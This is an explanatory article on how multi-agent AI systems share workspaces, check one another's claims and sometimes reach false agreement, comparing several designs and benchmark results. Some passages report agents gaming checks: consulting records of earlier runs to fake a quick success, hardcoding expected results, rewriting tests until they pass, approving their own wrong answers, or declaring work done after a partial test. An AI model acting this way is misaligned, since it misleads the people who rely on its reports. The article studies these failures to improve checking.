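# Shared workspaces in multi-agent AI research: coordination, mutual checking and false agreement

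## What is a shared workspace, and what does it mean for one agent to check another?

A shared workspace is a store that several AI agents can read and write while they work on one problem. It may be a whiteboard file, a forum, a directory of code or a library of finished results. Agents use it to divide the work, build on one another's findings and check them. The idea dates from the 1970s, when researchers built a speech-recognition program around a common store. They called the design a blackboard, and engineers still use the name. Checking is harder to define than posting or reading, because "a second agent approved this" can describe several different acts, some of which add almost nothing to what the first agent said.

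### What an agent is, and how two copies of one can differ

A language model is a program that takes text, cut into short units called tokens, and produces a likely continuation. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code runner or web search. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. On each turn of the loop, the model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and appends the output to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer, an error occurs, or the number of turns reaches a limit.

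The model's context is the text it receives at a given step. It includes the instructions, the tool descriptions, any documents the agent has loaded and the history of the work so far. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed while the agent works. So anything the agent has found out about a project since it started is in its context or in a file it can load.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components of an agent: the model, the tools and the instructions. If two agents run on the same model, only the tools, the instructions, the rest of the context and chance can set them apart. (Software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so two copies with the same input may still write different things.) An instruction such as "you are a sceptical reviewer" can change what an agent looks for, but it does not remove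 a mistaken belief that training left in the weights, and the agent under review has the same weights.

Contexts are also limited. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context fills up, and describes a common remedy in which a lead agent hands parts of the job to subagents that start with clean contexts. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and then return a summary of one or two thousand. This keeps the lead agent's context small, but whoever reads the summary gets the conclusion without most of the evidence.

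### The blackboard

In *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, Nii (1986) names Hearsay-II as the first blackboard system. A team at Carnegie Mellon University developed it between 1971 and 1976 to answer spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. The system had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Understanding speech is a good problem for a team of specialists because no one kind of knowledge is enough. The sound is noisy and can match many different words, and the grammar allows many sentences besides the one spoken.

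*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes the system's three parts in detail. One of these, the blackboard, is a common store with several levels, from segments of sound through syllables and words up to phrases. Every entry is a hypothesis, or an "educated guess", as Erman and Lesser (1978) call it in *Hearsay-II*. One entry might be that the word "by" occurs between 0.52 and 0.72 seconds into the recording, with a credibility rating of 80 out of 100. Links join each hypothesis to the ones that suggested it.

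The specialists are separate programs called knowledge sources. Each has a condition, which describes a pattern of entries on the blackboard, and an action, which adds or changes entries when that pattern appears. The programs never call one another. Erman and Lesser wanted to be able to add or replace a knowledge source without rewriting the rest, so they designed each one to run without information about which others exist. A control unit called the scheduler estimated how useful each waiting task would be and ran the most promising. More than 200 tasks were often waiting at once.

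Nii later compared the arrangement to people solving a jigsaw puzzle together, in a chapter of Barr, Cohen and Feigenbaum's *The Handbook of Artificial Intelligence Volume IV* (1989). The people stand in front of a sticky blackboard, each holding some of the pieces. Anyone who sees a place for a piece walks up and adds it, and the group can finish the puzzle without speaking. If the room has only one aisle, too narrow for more than one person at a time, a monitor has to choose who goes up next and so has a great deal of power over how the group solves the puzzle.

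### One spoken question, from guesses to answer

Erman and colleagues trace the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" through the system, simplifying a few minor details. The recording lasts 2.25 seconds. One program cuts it into segments and labels each with the speech sounds it might be, another proposes syllables, and a third looks up the syllables in a pronouncing dictionary and posts 90 guesses at words. Four are right ("are", "by", "and", "Feldman") and the other 86 are wrong. "Any" and "Feigenbaum" are not yet on the blackboard.

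Another program joins neighbouring words and posts four starting points. "Are", at the beginning of the recording, is rated 97, and "and Feldman", at the end, is rated 90. Both are correct. "Eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75) are wrong. The program PARSE then tests all four against the grammar. All four pass, including "Shaw and Marvin", which the grammar allows even though the speaker did not say it.

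The next two programs, PREDICT and VERIFY, work as a pair. PREDICT lists every word that the grammar allows beside a phrase, and VERIFY compares those words with the sound. After "are" the grammar allows 292 words, and VERIFY rejects 277 of them. Of the words left, "Reddy" scores highest, at 85. The correct word, "any", scores only 65, so the wrong phrase "are Reddy" now has a score of 91 and the right one, "are any", has 86. The programs do better at the other end of the recording, where VERIFY rejects 76 of the 100 words that could come before "and Feldman", and "Feigenbaum" scores highest, at 80. The grammar allows "seven" before "eight", but "seven" does not match the sound, so the system marks "eight" as rejected.

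The phrase on the right grows leftwards to "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" (rated 84). Ten words could precede it, and the search on the left has already put one of them, "any", on the blackboard. The two phrases join there to form a complete question, rated 85.

"Are Reddy" still has the higher score, so the system keeps searching. It extends the phrase to "are Reddy cited by", which scores 80 even though nobody said "Reddy". The grammar again allows only "any" as the next word, and "any" scores just 30 against that later part of the recording. Other extensions do no better, so the system stops searching and accepts the correct question.

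"Reddy" matched the sound of that one stretch of the recording better than "any" did. Evidence from other parts of the recording settled the matter, because the word had to fit with those parts too. More opinions about the same stretch would not have helped, and might well have strengthened the case for "Reddy", which was wrong.

The word "verified" also means less here than it seems to. If a predicted word is already on the blackboard and falls at the right moment, VERIFY marks it as verified without comparing it with the sound again. If the word is new, VERIFY may run WIZARD, the matching procedure that rated the first batch of words, on the same labelled segments. If the first program had mislabelled a segment, the guess and the check on it would probably both have been wrong.

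### From words to research claims

Language-model agents can use a store of this kind in much the same way. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) replaces the specialist programs with language models, and *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes coding agents that began to coordinate through a shared code repository without anyone having planned it. A Hearsay-II hypothesis had a fixed form, with a time span, a rating and links to its support, but an agent's post is usually prose and may include none of these. The specialist programs also differed by design, with one handling sounds and another grammar, whereas a team of agents may be many copies of one model.

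Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are trying to make a small model better at answering science questions. A trains one version with a technique called method X and one without it, then tests both on the same 200 questions. The version without method X gets 142 right (71%), and the version with it gets 148 right (74%). A posts that "method X raises accuracy by 3 points". This is a claim, meaning a statement posted as a result, with or without evidence. B reads the post and uses method X in its next experiment. C is the verifier, an agent or program whose task is to decide whether a claim is correct.

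C could check whether the post is plausible, and it is, because small gains from new training techniques are common. This kind of check catches absurd claims, such as a 30-point gain from renaming a file, but C can't use it to tell a true claim of 3 points from a false one. PARSE was in the same position with "Shaw and Marvin".

Or C could reread A's reasoning, if A has posted its working. C might notice that A trained the version with method X for longer than the plain one, making the comparison unfair. C might also look at the individual answers. Suppose method X gained 20 questions that the plain version missed and lost 14 that the plain version got right. A fair coin tossed 34 times gives a split at least that uneven about two times in five, so the 3 points could easily be luck. In all of this, C takes A's figures as given. If A made up the 148, or copied it from the wrong run, the reasoning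 based on it may still be flawless.

Rerunning A's code deals with that problem, because C can see whether the script produces 148. But a rerun also repeats the script's faults. If some of the test questions leaked into the training data, they leak again in the rerun, and if the script fixes the random seed (the number that determines all its "random" choices), C may get exactly 148. That would show that A reported its run correctly, but not that method X works. C therefore also needs to read the code, since a careful reader might spot the leak.

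The fourth check is to test the claim afresh. C writes its own version of method X from the description, collects new questions, and decides in advance what result would count against the claim. A bug in A's script cannot directly affect C's result. This takes the most work of the four checks, and a failure is hard to interpret because C's version may also have a bug. The two tests are still not fully independent, since A and C may misread the description of method X in the same way if they are copies of one model.

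C can post the same word, "verified", after any of the four checks. Unless the post also records what C did, an agent D that arrives later cannot tell whether C took a quick look or ran an experiment.

### Confirmation, repetition and inflation

Confirmation means that a second source of evidence supports the claim, as when C runs a fresh test on new questions and also finds a gain. It comes in degrees and depends on which mistake is being checked for. If A's script still shows a gain when run with a new random seed, that is evidence against the gain having come from one lucky seed, but it gives no evidence about whether test questions leaked.

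Repetition presents the same evidence again. B writes "since method X gives 3 points, I will use it from now on", and C replies that the figure looks right. D now finds three posts in favour of method X, all based on A's single run of one script. According to Nii's chapter in Barr and colleagues, Hearsay-II calculated its confidence in a hypothesis by adding up the confidence attached to the supporting evidence. This makes sense when each item is separate, but an agent that added up posts in this way would count A's experiment three times. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence when they are often wrong together.

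Some repetition is hard to recognise. Suppose B combines method X with a second technique, method Y, and reaches 76%, but never runs method Y without method X. The whole improvement over the plain model might be due to method Y, so B's result isn't independent support for A, even though B used method X and did well. B has a new result about the combination, but the only evidence for method X on its own is still A's 200 questions.

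Inflation means that a claim becomes stronger than its evidence. A's full result is that method X scored 74% against 71% in one run each on 200 science questions. A's post leaves out the number of runs and questions. B then writes in its notes that method X "reliably" adds 3 points, and a summary for the rest of the team describes method X as improving reasoning and C as having verified this. Each step is small, and the agents may not have intended to mislead anyone. The summary also overstates C's check, because C only read the post and may have approved the modest version of the claim. A claim can be inflated even when the original is true, since method X may help a little on science questions and do nothing for reasoning in general.

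## How do current systems organise posting, reading and checking?

In the example of method X, three agents could post and read whatever they liked. Working systems have stricter rules, which affect how far a claim like "method X raises accuracy by 3 points" spreads before anyone looks at its evidence. In some systems, one agent reads every finding and assigns every task, while in others, agents post to a common log and choose their own tasks. Developers have mostly tested each system as a whole, for accuracy, speed and cost, so their results give little evidence of how much the checking contributes.

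### An orchestrator with subagents

An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns work and decides what the other agents see. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes one that answers questions by searching the web. A lead agent makes a plan and creates subagents, giving each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. The subagents search in parallel and report to the lead agent, which either orders more searches or writes up the findings. A citation agent then reads the report and the documents and adds sources to the statements.

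Say a user asks which training methods help small models with science questions. One subagent finds a blog post that credits method X with 3 points, judges the page good enough and returns a sentence about it. The other subagents never see that sentence. The lead agent puts the figure in its report, and the citation agent links it to the blog post. A reader can follow the link, but it shows only that the blog post contains the figure. Human testers of Anthropic's system noticed that early versions tended to choose content farms, which publish pages designed to rank well in search engines, over academic papers, and the engineers had to add advice on source quality to the prompts.

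On an internal Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Much of that gain may come from more searching. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents use about four times as many. Anthropic gives no result for the system without its citation agent.

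Since everything passes through the lead agent, it is also the bottleneck. It waits for a whole batch of subagents to finish and cannot redirect them while they work, so one slow search can hold up the rest. Vague instructions led to duplicated work. In a search about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

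Detail can also be lost when information passes through an orchestrator. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces a failed run of AOrchestra, another system with an orchestrator. The agents were trying to speed up searches in Django, a toolkit for building websites. A subagent found that merging several search conditions into one call was unsafe because it can change the results. The main agent softened this correct warning into a trade-off, in which merging would help "for many use cases", and the run failed. Mao and colleagues built a rival system and picked this example to show its advantages, so we can't tell from it how often such losses happen.

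### A blackboard with a control agent

In Han and Zhang's system, LbMAS, every agent reads the whole blackboard. A control unit, which is itself a language model, reads the question and the board and chooses who acts next. Some agents are experts that the system creates for the question, and the others have fixed jobs. A planner breaks up the problem, a critic points out errors and makes the agents responsible reconsider, and a conflict-resolver calls agents with contradictory posts into a private discussion. A cleaner deletes useless or repeated posts. A decider ends the work once it judges that the board holds enough for an answer.

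If A posts its claim about method X here, every agent sees it immediately. The critic might object that 200 questions are too few to establish a gain of 3 points. However, Han and Zhang did not give their agents the means to write and run code, so the critic can reread A's argument but cannot rerun the experiment. The cleaner could also mistake the objection for clutter and delete it. If the decider has not settled the matter after four rounds, every agent gives an answer. The system then chooses by agreement, picking the answer with the highest total similarity to the others.

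Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six sets of questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, assigning each agent one of two models at random. LbMAS averaged 81.7%, 1.6 points more than the better model, Qwen 2.5, scored alone (80.1%). The 4.3-point lead they report is over the average of the two models, each reasoning step by step alone. On MATH, one of the two mathematics sets, Qwen alone scored 76.4% and the mixed team 72.8%, but a team of only Qwen agents scored 78.6%.

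Han and Zhang also ran ablations, which are tests with one part of a system removed or changed. When they removed the control unit and let agents decide when to post, accuracy hardly changed, but token use on MATH rose from 4.7 million to 13.9 million, so the control unit mainly saves tokens. When the cleaner marked redundant posts instead of deleting them, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points on the three sets tested. They did not try removing the critic or the conflict-resolver, which are the parts that do the checking.

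In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) use a blackboard for the narrower job of finding the right files in a data lake (a large, loosely organised collection of data). The main agent posts a request without addressing it to anyone. One helper searches the web, and each of the others has already studied one group of files. Each helper decides for itself whether it can answer. The helpers reply on a second board that only the main agent can read. Salemi and colleagues separated the boards to stop the helpers from influencing one another.

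Here the main agent might ask where the results for method X are. One helper replies with a file name and some code for loading it. A second helper may have a corrected version of the same results and can offer that file, but it doesn't see the first helper's reply, so it can't object to it. The main agent has to notice that the two files disagree. It can run code and it writes the final program, so it makes the final decision.

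Running the code catches crashes but not a plausible calculation on the wrong data. Salemi and colleagues give an example from a comparison system in which the main agent assigned tasks to named helpers. The question required a particular protein score, but the agent used a more general measure from another file. Its program produced 74 instead of the correct answer, 60.

The blackboard beat the best alternative by a relative 13% to 57%, depending on the model. The 57% gain comes from the weakest model, whose average score rose only from 5.0% to 7.9%. With Claude Opus 4, the score rose from 27.6% to 31.4%. In a sample of 50 questions, the blackboard cost 1.8 times as much as assigning the tasks and took about as long. Salemi and colleagues varied the number of steps, the grouping of the files and the use of web search, but none of these changes isolates the effect of checking.

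### A shared log without a controller

Mao and colleagues' system, DELM, has no main agent. When they tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on building a games console in software, its main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for subagents. Four DELM agents spent 2% of their time waiting on the same task and finished 5.5 times faster.

DELM has a queue of tasks and a shared log. Any agent can add a task to the queue or claim an open one, and the first agent to claim a task gets it. In the log, a FACT entry records a finding that observations support, and a FAIL entry records an approach or hypothesis that they contradict. Both have fields for the scope of the finding and the evidence for it. Agents can attach files, and others can copy these into their own workspaces. If copying would overwrite local changes that the software cannot account for, the software blocks the copy, and the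 copying agent has to reconcile the two versions. Each agent eventually submits its own complete solution.

A's post about method X would be more informative here than in free prose, because A could enter "200 science questions, one run each" in the scope field and attach its script. If B discovers that test questions leaked into the training data, it adds a FAIL entry describing the problem, since nobody can change an entry after posting it. The FAIL entry stays open until someone deals with it. Before submitting, every agent must read the log and resolve any failures that affect its own solution.

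But no agent is assigned to look for the leak. Mao and colleagues tell their agents not to create separate tasks for verification, testing, review or reproduction, even if another agent asks for one. Each agent still checks its own solution against the original task, but it may reuse the others' evidence without repeating their tests. A's claim therefore remains a FACT unless an agent happens to find the leak.

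Reviews may be best used sparingly. On ten long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, telling Claude Code to use its subagents cut its accuracy from 71.7% to 50.0%. Most of the failed runs timed out or ended with no solution, often because the main agent held back the final version while it waited for subagents or did more rounds of review.

Mao and colleagues also tested DELM on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work by typing commands into a live computer. Two DELM agents running on GPT-6 Astra averaged 85.0%, against 71.7% for a single agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. With Claude Opus 5.5, DELM scored 93.3%, against 81.7% for a single agent in Claude Code. These are small tests, and the GPT-6 result had a standard deviation of 13 points across three runs.

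Four agents were faster than two, but 3 to 4 points less accurate. Mao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to reuse. Each agent in the larger team builds less of its own solution and takes more from the others, so one faulty component can end up in several submissions. This explanation is plausible, and the result is what one would expect if agents reuse work without checking it closely, but a difference this small on ten tasks could also be chance.

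In separate ablations of DELM, Mao and colleagues stopped agents from posting partial results, hid what the others were working on, or replaced the log with direct messages. Each change slowed two agents to roughly the speed of one, and accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points. The hidden-status test shows how easily agents duplicate work when they can't see what others are doing. In a normal run, two agents designing an optical device began tuning the same five dimensions, but one stopped when it saw the other's post. They did not test DELM with a dedicated verifier or without its FAIL entries.

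### An accidental blackboard

Ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks ended up with a similar arrangement without meaning to. Edwards-Alexander describes how they spent four days building a system that helps airlines recover from disruptions, such as a broken aircraft or a sick crew member. Their coding agents all worked in one repository, which stores code and records every change. The agents also kept their plans there, linked to numbered sections of the specification.

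With so many agents at work, the automated process for building and testing the code began to have problems. The engineers told the agents to continually fetch everyone's latest changes and submit their own. The agents' plans were shared along with the code, and the agents started using them to coordinate. One would mark a line of its plan as in progress, and the others would leave that work alone. When it finished, they received the code with notes on how it worked. For example, an agent writing a search for recovery plans could see when the component that tests such plans was ready to connect.

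In a repository like this, A's claim about method X would probably be a note beside a completed item in a plan. The build process would test A's code but not the note, and B could read the note as soon as A posted it.

The constant updates then overloaded the build process, because the agents were sharing progress and having their work checked through the same channel. The engineers told the agents to submit only larger, more coherent pieces of work, so the agents no longer got regular updates on one another's progress. Edwards-Alexander now thinks that agents should have a separate place for messages, and has started building one. He is not convinced that he could reliably get agents to coordinate like this again. The account includes no comparison with agents that could not see the plans.

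### A team of agents as a product

*Google Antigravity Built an OS* (Google, 2026) describes the May preview of a ready-made team of agents in Google's coding tool, Antigravity. A Sentinel deals with the user, an Orchestrator splits up the work, an Explorer proposes strategies and a Worker writes the code. The Reviewer reads the Worker's changes, the Critic runs tests designed to break the solution, and the Auditor looks for cheating, such as code that contains the expected test result instead of calculating it. When the Orchestrator judges that the work is finished, the system forces a final audit before the Sentinel tells the user.

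For method X, the Reviewer would read A's script, the Critic would try to make it fail, and the Auditor would look for the number 148 typed directly into the code. This is more checking than any of the other designs provide. These checks might still miss a lucky result, unless the Critic thought to repeat the experiment on new questions.

Google tested the team by having it build a simple operating system that could run the game Doom. From a single prompt, 93 subagents built it for $917. The first success had come suspiciously quickly, and the engineers found that it was misleading because the agents were consulting records of earlier runs left in the shared store. The engineers then added measures against cheating. Google does not report how the team performs without the Auditor.

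In August, Google (2026) announced that the feature's team had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, whose proof passed the proof checker Lean. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork*, from 13 November 2026, reports further results in chemistry and machine-learning engineering and describes all the work as a collaboration with human experts.

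By November, Google was putting more weight on automatic tests, which it calls falsifiers. KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026), a German news report on the announcement, explains that agents try several solutions in parallel and falsifiers are used to determine which ones work. A falsifier can be a set of software tests, a simulator or a proof checker. Each agent receives only the files and tools needed for its part of the job. When the team rewrites a large program, it starts on a module only after the modules it depends on compile, and it checks the result against the original tests. This is meant to stop agents from putting in placeholders or rewriting a test until it passes.

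A falsifier for method X could be a script that measures accuracy on questions A has never seen. The script's result would then determine whether the claim is rejected, though someone would still have to choose suitable questions for testing it.

### How often does the checking fail?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring what checking contributes. They collected 1,642 run records from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. Verification problems made up 23.5% of all failures. In 9.1% of all failures an agent checked something and wrongly passed it, in 8.2% the check was missing or incomplete, and in 6.2% the agents stopped too early. System design faults (44.2%) and misunderstandings between agents (32.3%) were more common. These figures may understate the importance of verification, because a good final check could also have caught some of the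 mistakes in the other two groups.

Cemri and colleagues also added a verification step to ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company, and task success improved by 15.6%. This is the most direct evidence that checking helps, but it comes from only one system. The extra step also gave the agents more time on the problem, which may explain some of the gain.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same scheme to agents that investigate faults. Its figures for verification (23.5% overall), missing checks and incorrect checks match those of Cemri and colleagues, so it is probably repeating their count. It adds a comparison of failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, 66% of failed runs contained an incorrect check, against 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap is true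 by definition, because an agent that approves its own wrong answer has both failed and checked incorrectly. The 50% rate in GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs is more surprising. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the faults in agents' discussions in more detail, but it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't allow the same comparison.

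In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, 75% of failures were silent, meaning that the agents got something wrong without triggering an error, so software that watches only for crashes would miss them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this can happen in forecasting. Agents worked in a fixed sequence, each passing its output to the next, and the last one gave a confident probability, although none of the later agents had checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

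### The designs side by side

| System | Who posts and who reads | Who chooses the next task | Where checking happens | Who has the last word | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research with a citation agent | Subagents report only to the lead agent | Lead agent | Subagents judge sources; citation agent attaches them | Lead agent | Waiting; duplicated searches |
| LbMAS | All agents post and read | Control unit | Critic and conflict-resolver | Decider, or the answer most like the others | Cleaner may delete useful posts |
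| Data-discovery blackboard | Main agent posts requests; only it reads the replies | Main agent asks; helpers volunteer | Main agent compares replies and runs code | Main agent | More tokens; helpers cannot correct one another |
| DELM | All agents post and read | Each agent, from a queue | Each agent checks its own solution; anyone can post a FAIL | Each agent, for its own submission | Shared defects; conflicting edits |
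| Thoughtworks repository | All agents post and read | Engineers and agents, using shared plans | Automatic build and tests | No fixed rule | Overloaded build process |
| Antigravity team, May 2026 | Specialists report to the Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Reviewer, Critic and Auditor | Auditor, before the Sentinel reports | Many model calls |

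## When does sharing findings beat working separately?

To find out what sharing adds, researchers have to compare a team with the same number of agents working separately on the same budget. On Mao and colleagues' long terminal tasks, two DELM agents scored 85.0% and one Codex agent scored 71.7%. This doesn't show that sharing helped, because two agents that never communicate also get two chances at each task. If each succeeded 71.7% of the time and their failures were unrelated, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because both agents would tend to fail on the hardest tasks.

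### A fair comparison

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compares team@k, the result of k agents that communicate, with best@k, the best result from k agents that don't. Suppose a model solves a game in 2 out of 10 separate attempts. Best@3 is the chance that three of those attempts, chosen at random, include at least one success. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 contain only failures, so best@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

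Best@k is realistic only if someone can tell which result is best. If three agents each hand in a program and only one works, a good set of tests will find it, and the group gets full credit. Without such tests, a group that picks at random is right one time in three, so best@k is an upper limit it can't reach in practice.

Equal budgets are also hard to arrange. Agents that communicate use tokens to read and write posts, so a team may use more tokens than the same number of separate agents working for the same time. If a team instead has to share one agent's budget, each member can do very little.

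### One directory and no assigned roles

Park and colleagues start k copies of one model in the same computing environment, with identical instructions and no orchestrator. Each agent has its own context and a private folder. The agents share files for findings, evidence against ideas, and scores, as well as a coordination file that starts empty so they can write their own rules in it. Each agent first claims a numbered slot and writes down its approach, and it must choose another approach if an agent in a lower-numbered slot has already taken that one.

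The instructions are meant to stop the agents from all doing the same thing. Each agent should keep its own approach unless another clearly beats it on a measured, reproduced result, and even if it switches, it should keep one real difference. It should also spend part of its effort trying to disprove the leading idea. After three attempts without improvement, it should switch to a structurally different approach.

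| Task and model | Separate agents | Team | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 games, Sonnet 4.6, k = 3 | 1.4% solved | 4.6% solved | 64 single and 20 team runs per game |
| ARC-AGI-3 games, Sonnet 4.6, k = 5 | 2.2% solved | 8.0% solved | 64 single and 20 team runs per game |
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 0.883 | 0.945 | 60 single agents, 20 teams of three |
| Packing, Opus 4.6, 72 hours | 0.893 | 0.922 | 12 single agents, 2 teams of four |
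| Packing, Sonnet 4.6, 72 hours | 0.891 | 0.910 | 12 single agents, 2 teams of four |
| Digit classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 hours | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes (smaller is better) | 4 single agents, 1 team of four |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Sonnet 4.6, k = 2 | 62.4% solved | 60.7% solved | 4 single and 2 team runs per task |

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of grid games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls by playing. On each level, it can take up to five times as many actions as a human baseline. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve the games easily, so Park and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes one alone. Thinking and posting notes don't count as actions, so a note about what a control does can save the next agent several actions. Each agent still has to play every level itself. When one runs out of actions, the others can still use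 its notes.

A team of three solved as many games as 13 separate agents, and a team of five solved as many as 33. On the game LP85, all 64 single runs failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. The gain in games solved comes from only four of the 25 games, and no team of five finished any of the other 21, so a different set of games could give quite different figures from 13 and 33. On average, teams of five did get further than the best of five separate agents in 18 of the 25 games.

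The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. But Park and colleagues calculate that separate agents would need 3.8 times a team's tokens to match its solve rate for k = 3, and 4.9 times for k = 5. The whole-run totals imply smaller ratios, of about two and three, so Park and colleagues may be counting the team's tokens only up to the point where it reached its final solve rate. Either way, a team needs fewer tokens than separate agents to reach the same solve rate.

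### How the teams made progress

In the packing task, agents write a program that fits flat pieces made of squares into as small a rectangle as possible. A scorer runs the program on 70 hidden cases and returns the average share of the rectangle that the pieces fill. Agents can submit as often as they like. Four agents in *CORAL* (2026) set the previous best score of 0.894. CORAL's agents also share a memory of earlier solutions and their scores.

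In the three-hour run that scored 0.945, one idea passed between agents. Agent a1 noticed that the early methods left gaps that later pieces couldn't fill, so it proposed putting each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares. Its own version was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour. Agent a2 read a1's message but not its code, wrote a faster version, and raised the score to nearly 0.87. It then made the program try every orientation of each piece, which took the score past 0.90. Agent a3 added a bonus for touching the walls of the box. The strongest single agent also tried the contact idea but didn't get it to work as well in three hours.

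So a2 tried an idea that a1 had proposed but had not yet got to work. It didn't have to trust a1, because the scorer would soon show whether the idea was any good.

The packing scores come from the best run on each side, so they show what a team can reach but not what a typical team achieves. The 72-hour teams scored lower than the best three-hour team, probably because each model had only two 72-hour teams.

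For the digit classifier, agents had to write the smallest program that reads at least 99.4% of 10,000 handwritten digits correctly. The best human solution is 2,461 bytes. The four agents began with different designs, but within ten minutes of a1 posting a 5,329-byte network, the other three had adopted it. All four then improved different parts of it. Late in the run, a1's latest version was 1,993 bytes and the team's record was 1,970. a1 then combined its version with a2's design for the final layer, which brought it down to 1,959 bytes, and a2 saved two more by reordering some numbers.

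This is one team run, so it can't show how often a team would do this well. The winning program reads 99.41% of the test digits correctly, one more digit than required. The agents could keep submitting new versions until one passed, so its accuracy on new digits might be slightly lower, though its size is exact.

### Why passing on progress saves time

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task needs m improvements, one after another, and agent i would take a time X<sub>ij</sub> to find improvement j. Separate agents finish when the fastest of them has found all m. In a team, everyone moves on as soon as anyone finds the next improvement:

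$$T_{\text{best}} = \min_i \sum_j X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_j \min_i X_{ij}$$

Say one agent would take 1, 6 and 2 hours over three steps, and another would take 5, 2 and 3. Working separately, they finish after 9 and 10 hours, so the best time is 9 hours. If they work as a team, each step takes only as long as the faster agent needs, so they finish in 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 hours.

The advantage of sharing findings grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, each taking a lone agent one hour on average, and the chance of success in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the agent has been trying. The chance that at least one of four separate agents finishes within five hours is about 12%, compared with more than 99% for four agents that share their findings.

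The model assumes that passing on progress takes no time or effort, that every agent can recognise an improvement, and that the agents search independently after each one. If the four agents instead copy one another so closely that they amount to two separate searches, the team's chance of success falls to 54%. If they amount to one search, it falls to 3%, and they would do better working separately. A team has no advantage on a one-step task, because the two formulas are then the same.

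### Too little compute

Sharing findings puts agents at a disadvantage at first. On ARC-AGI-3, separate agents did better until each had written about 400,000 tokens. The digit-classifier team trailed for its first hour, and the packing teams took between one and a half and four hours to gain a lasting lead.

Park and colleagues also split one agent's action budget among five teammates on two of the games, LP85 and SB26. No team got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of SB26, and a single agent with the whole budget did better on both. Giving one agent five times the usual budget didn't help much. The agent never finished SB26, which teams with full budgets solved in 15% of runs.

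Budget splitting probably also explains some of the losses that Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping total compute equal. The results ranged from an 80.8% improvement on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, to a 70.0% loss on a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones. Agents working separately had the 70.0% loss, but all the teams that communicated did worse than a single agent there too. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already scored above about 45%. This is only a rule of thumb, because their statistical model accounts for 37% of the variation in performance.

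### No clear measure of progress

Terminal-Bench 2.0, an older version of the benchmark that Mao and colleagues used, has 89 tasks. The official grader runs only after the agents have finished, and the tests they can run beforehand may miss faults. In one task, agents set up a mailing list. The test available to them checks that people can subscribe, but the grader also checks announcements and unsubscribing. An agent could pass the first test and post that the job was done, and its partner might then stop looking for faults.

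Two communicating agents solved 60.7% of the tasks, against 62.4% for two separate agents and 52.5% for a single agent. The pairs differ by about one and a half tasks, so this is best read as a tie. The separate pair also had an advantage, because the grader could accept either of its two finished attempts, while the communicating pair had only one. Park and colleagues attribute the result partly to the weak feedback, but they didn't test the same tasks with better feedback.

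### Bigger teams copy more

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, repeated the comparison on 12 tasks with automatic scorers, including writing formal proofs and fast code for graphics chips. They used a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, and gave each team a forum with no manager. A team of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. On one machine-learning task, a team scored 79.0 on average, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten separate agents.

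With 100 agents, splitting them into several teams usually worked best. Ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N attempts is roughly the average score plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln N). Working in a team raises the average, and running several teams instead of one raises N, which gives more chances of an unusually good result.

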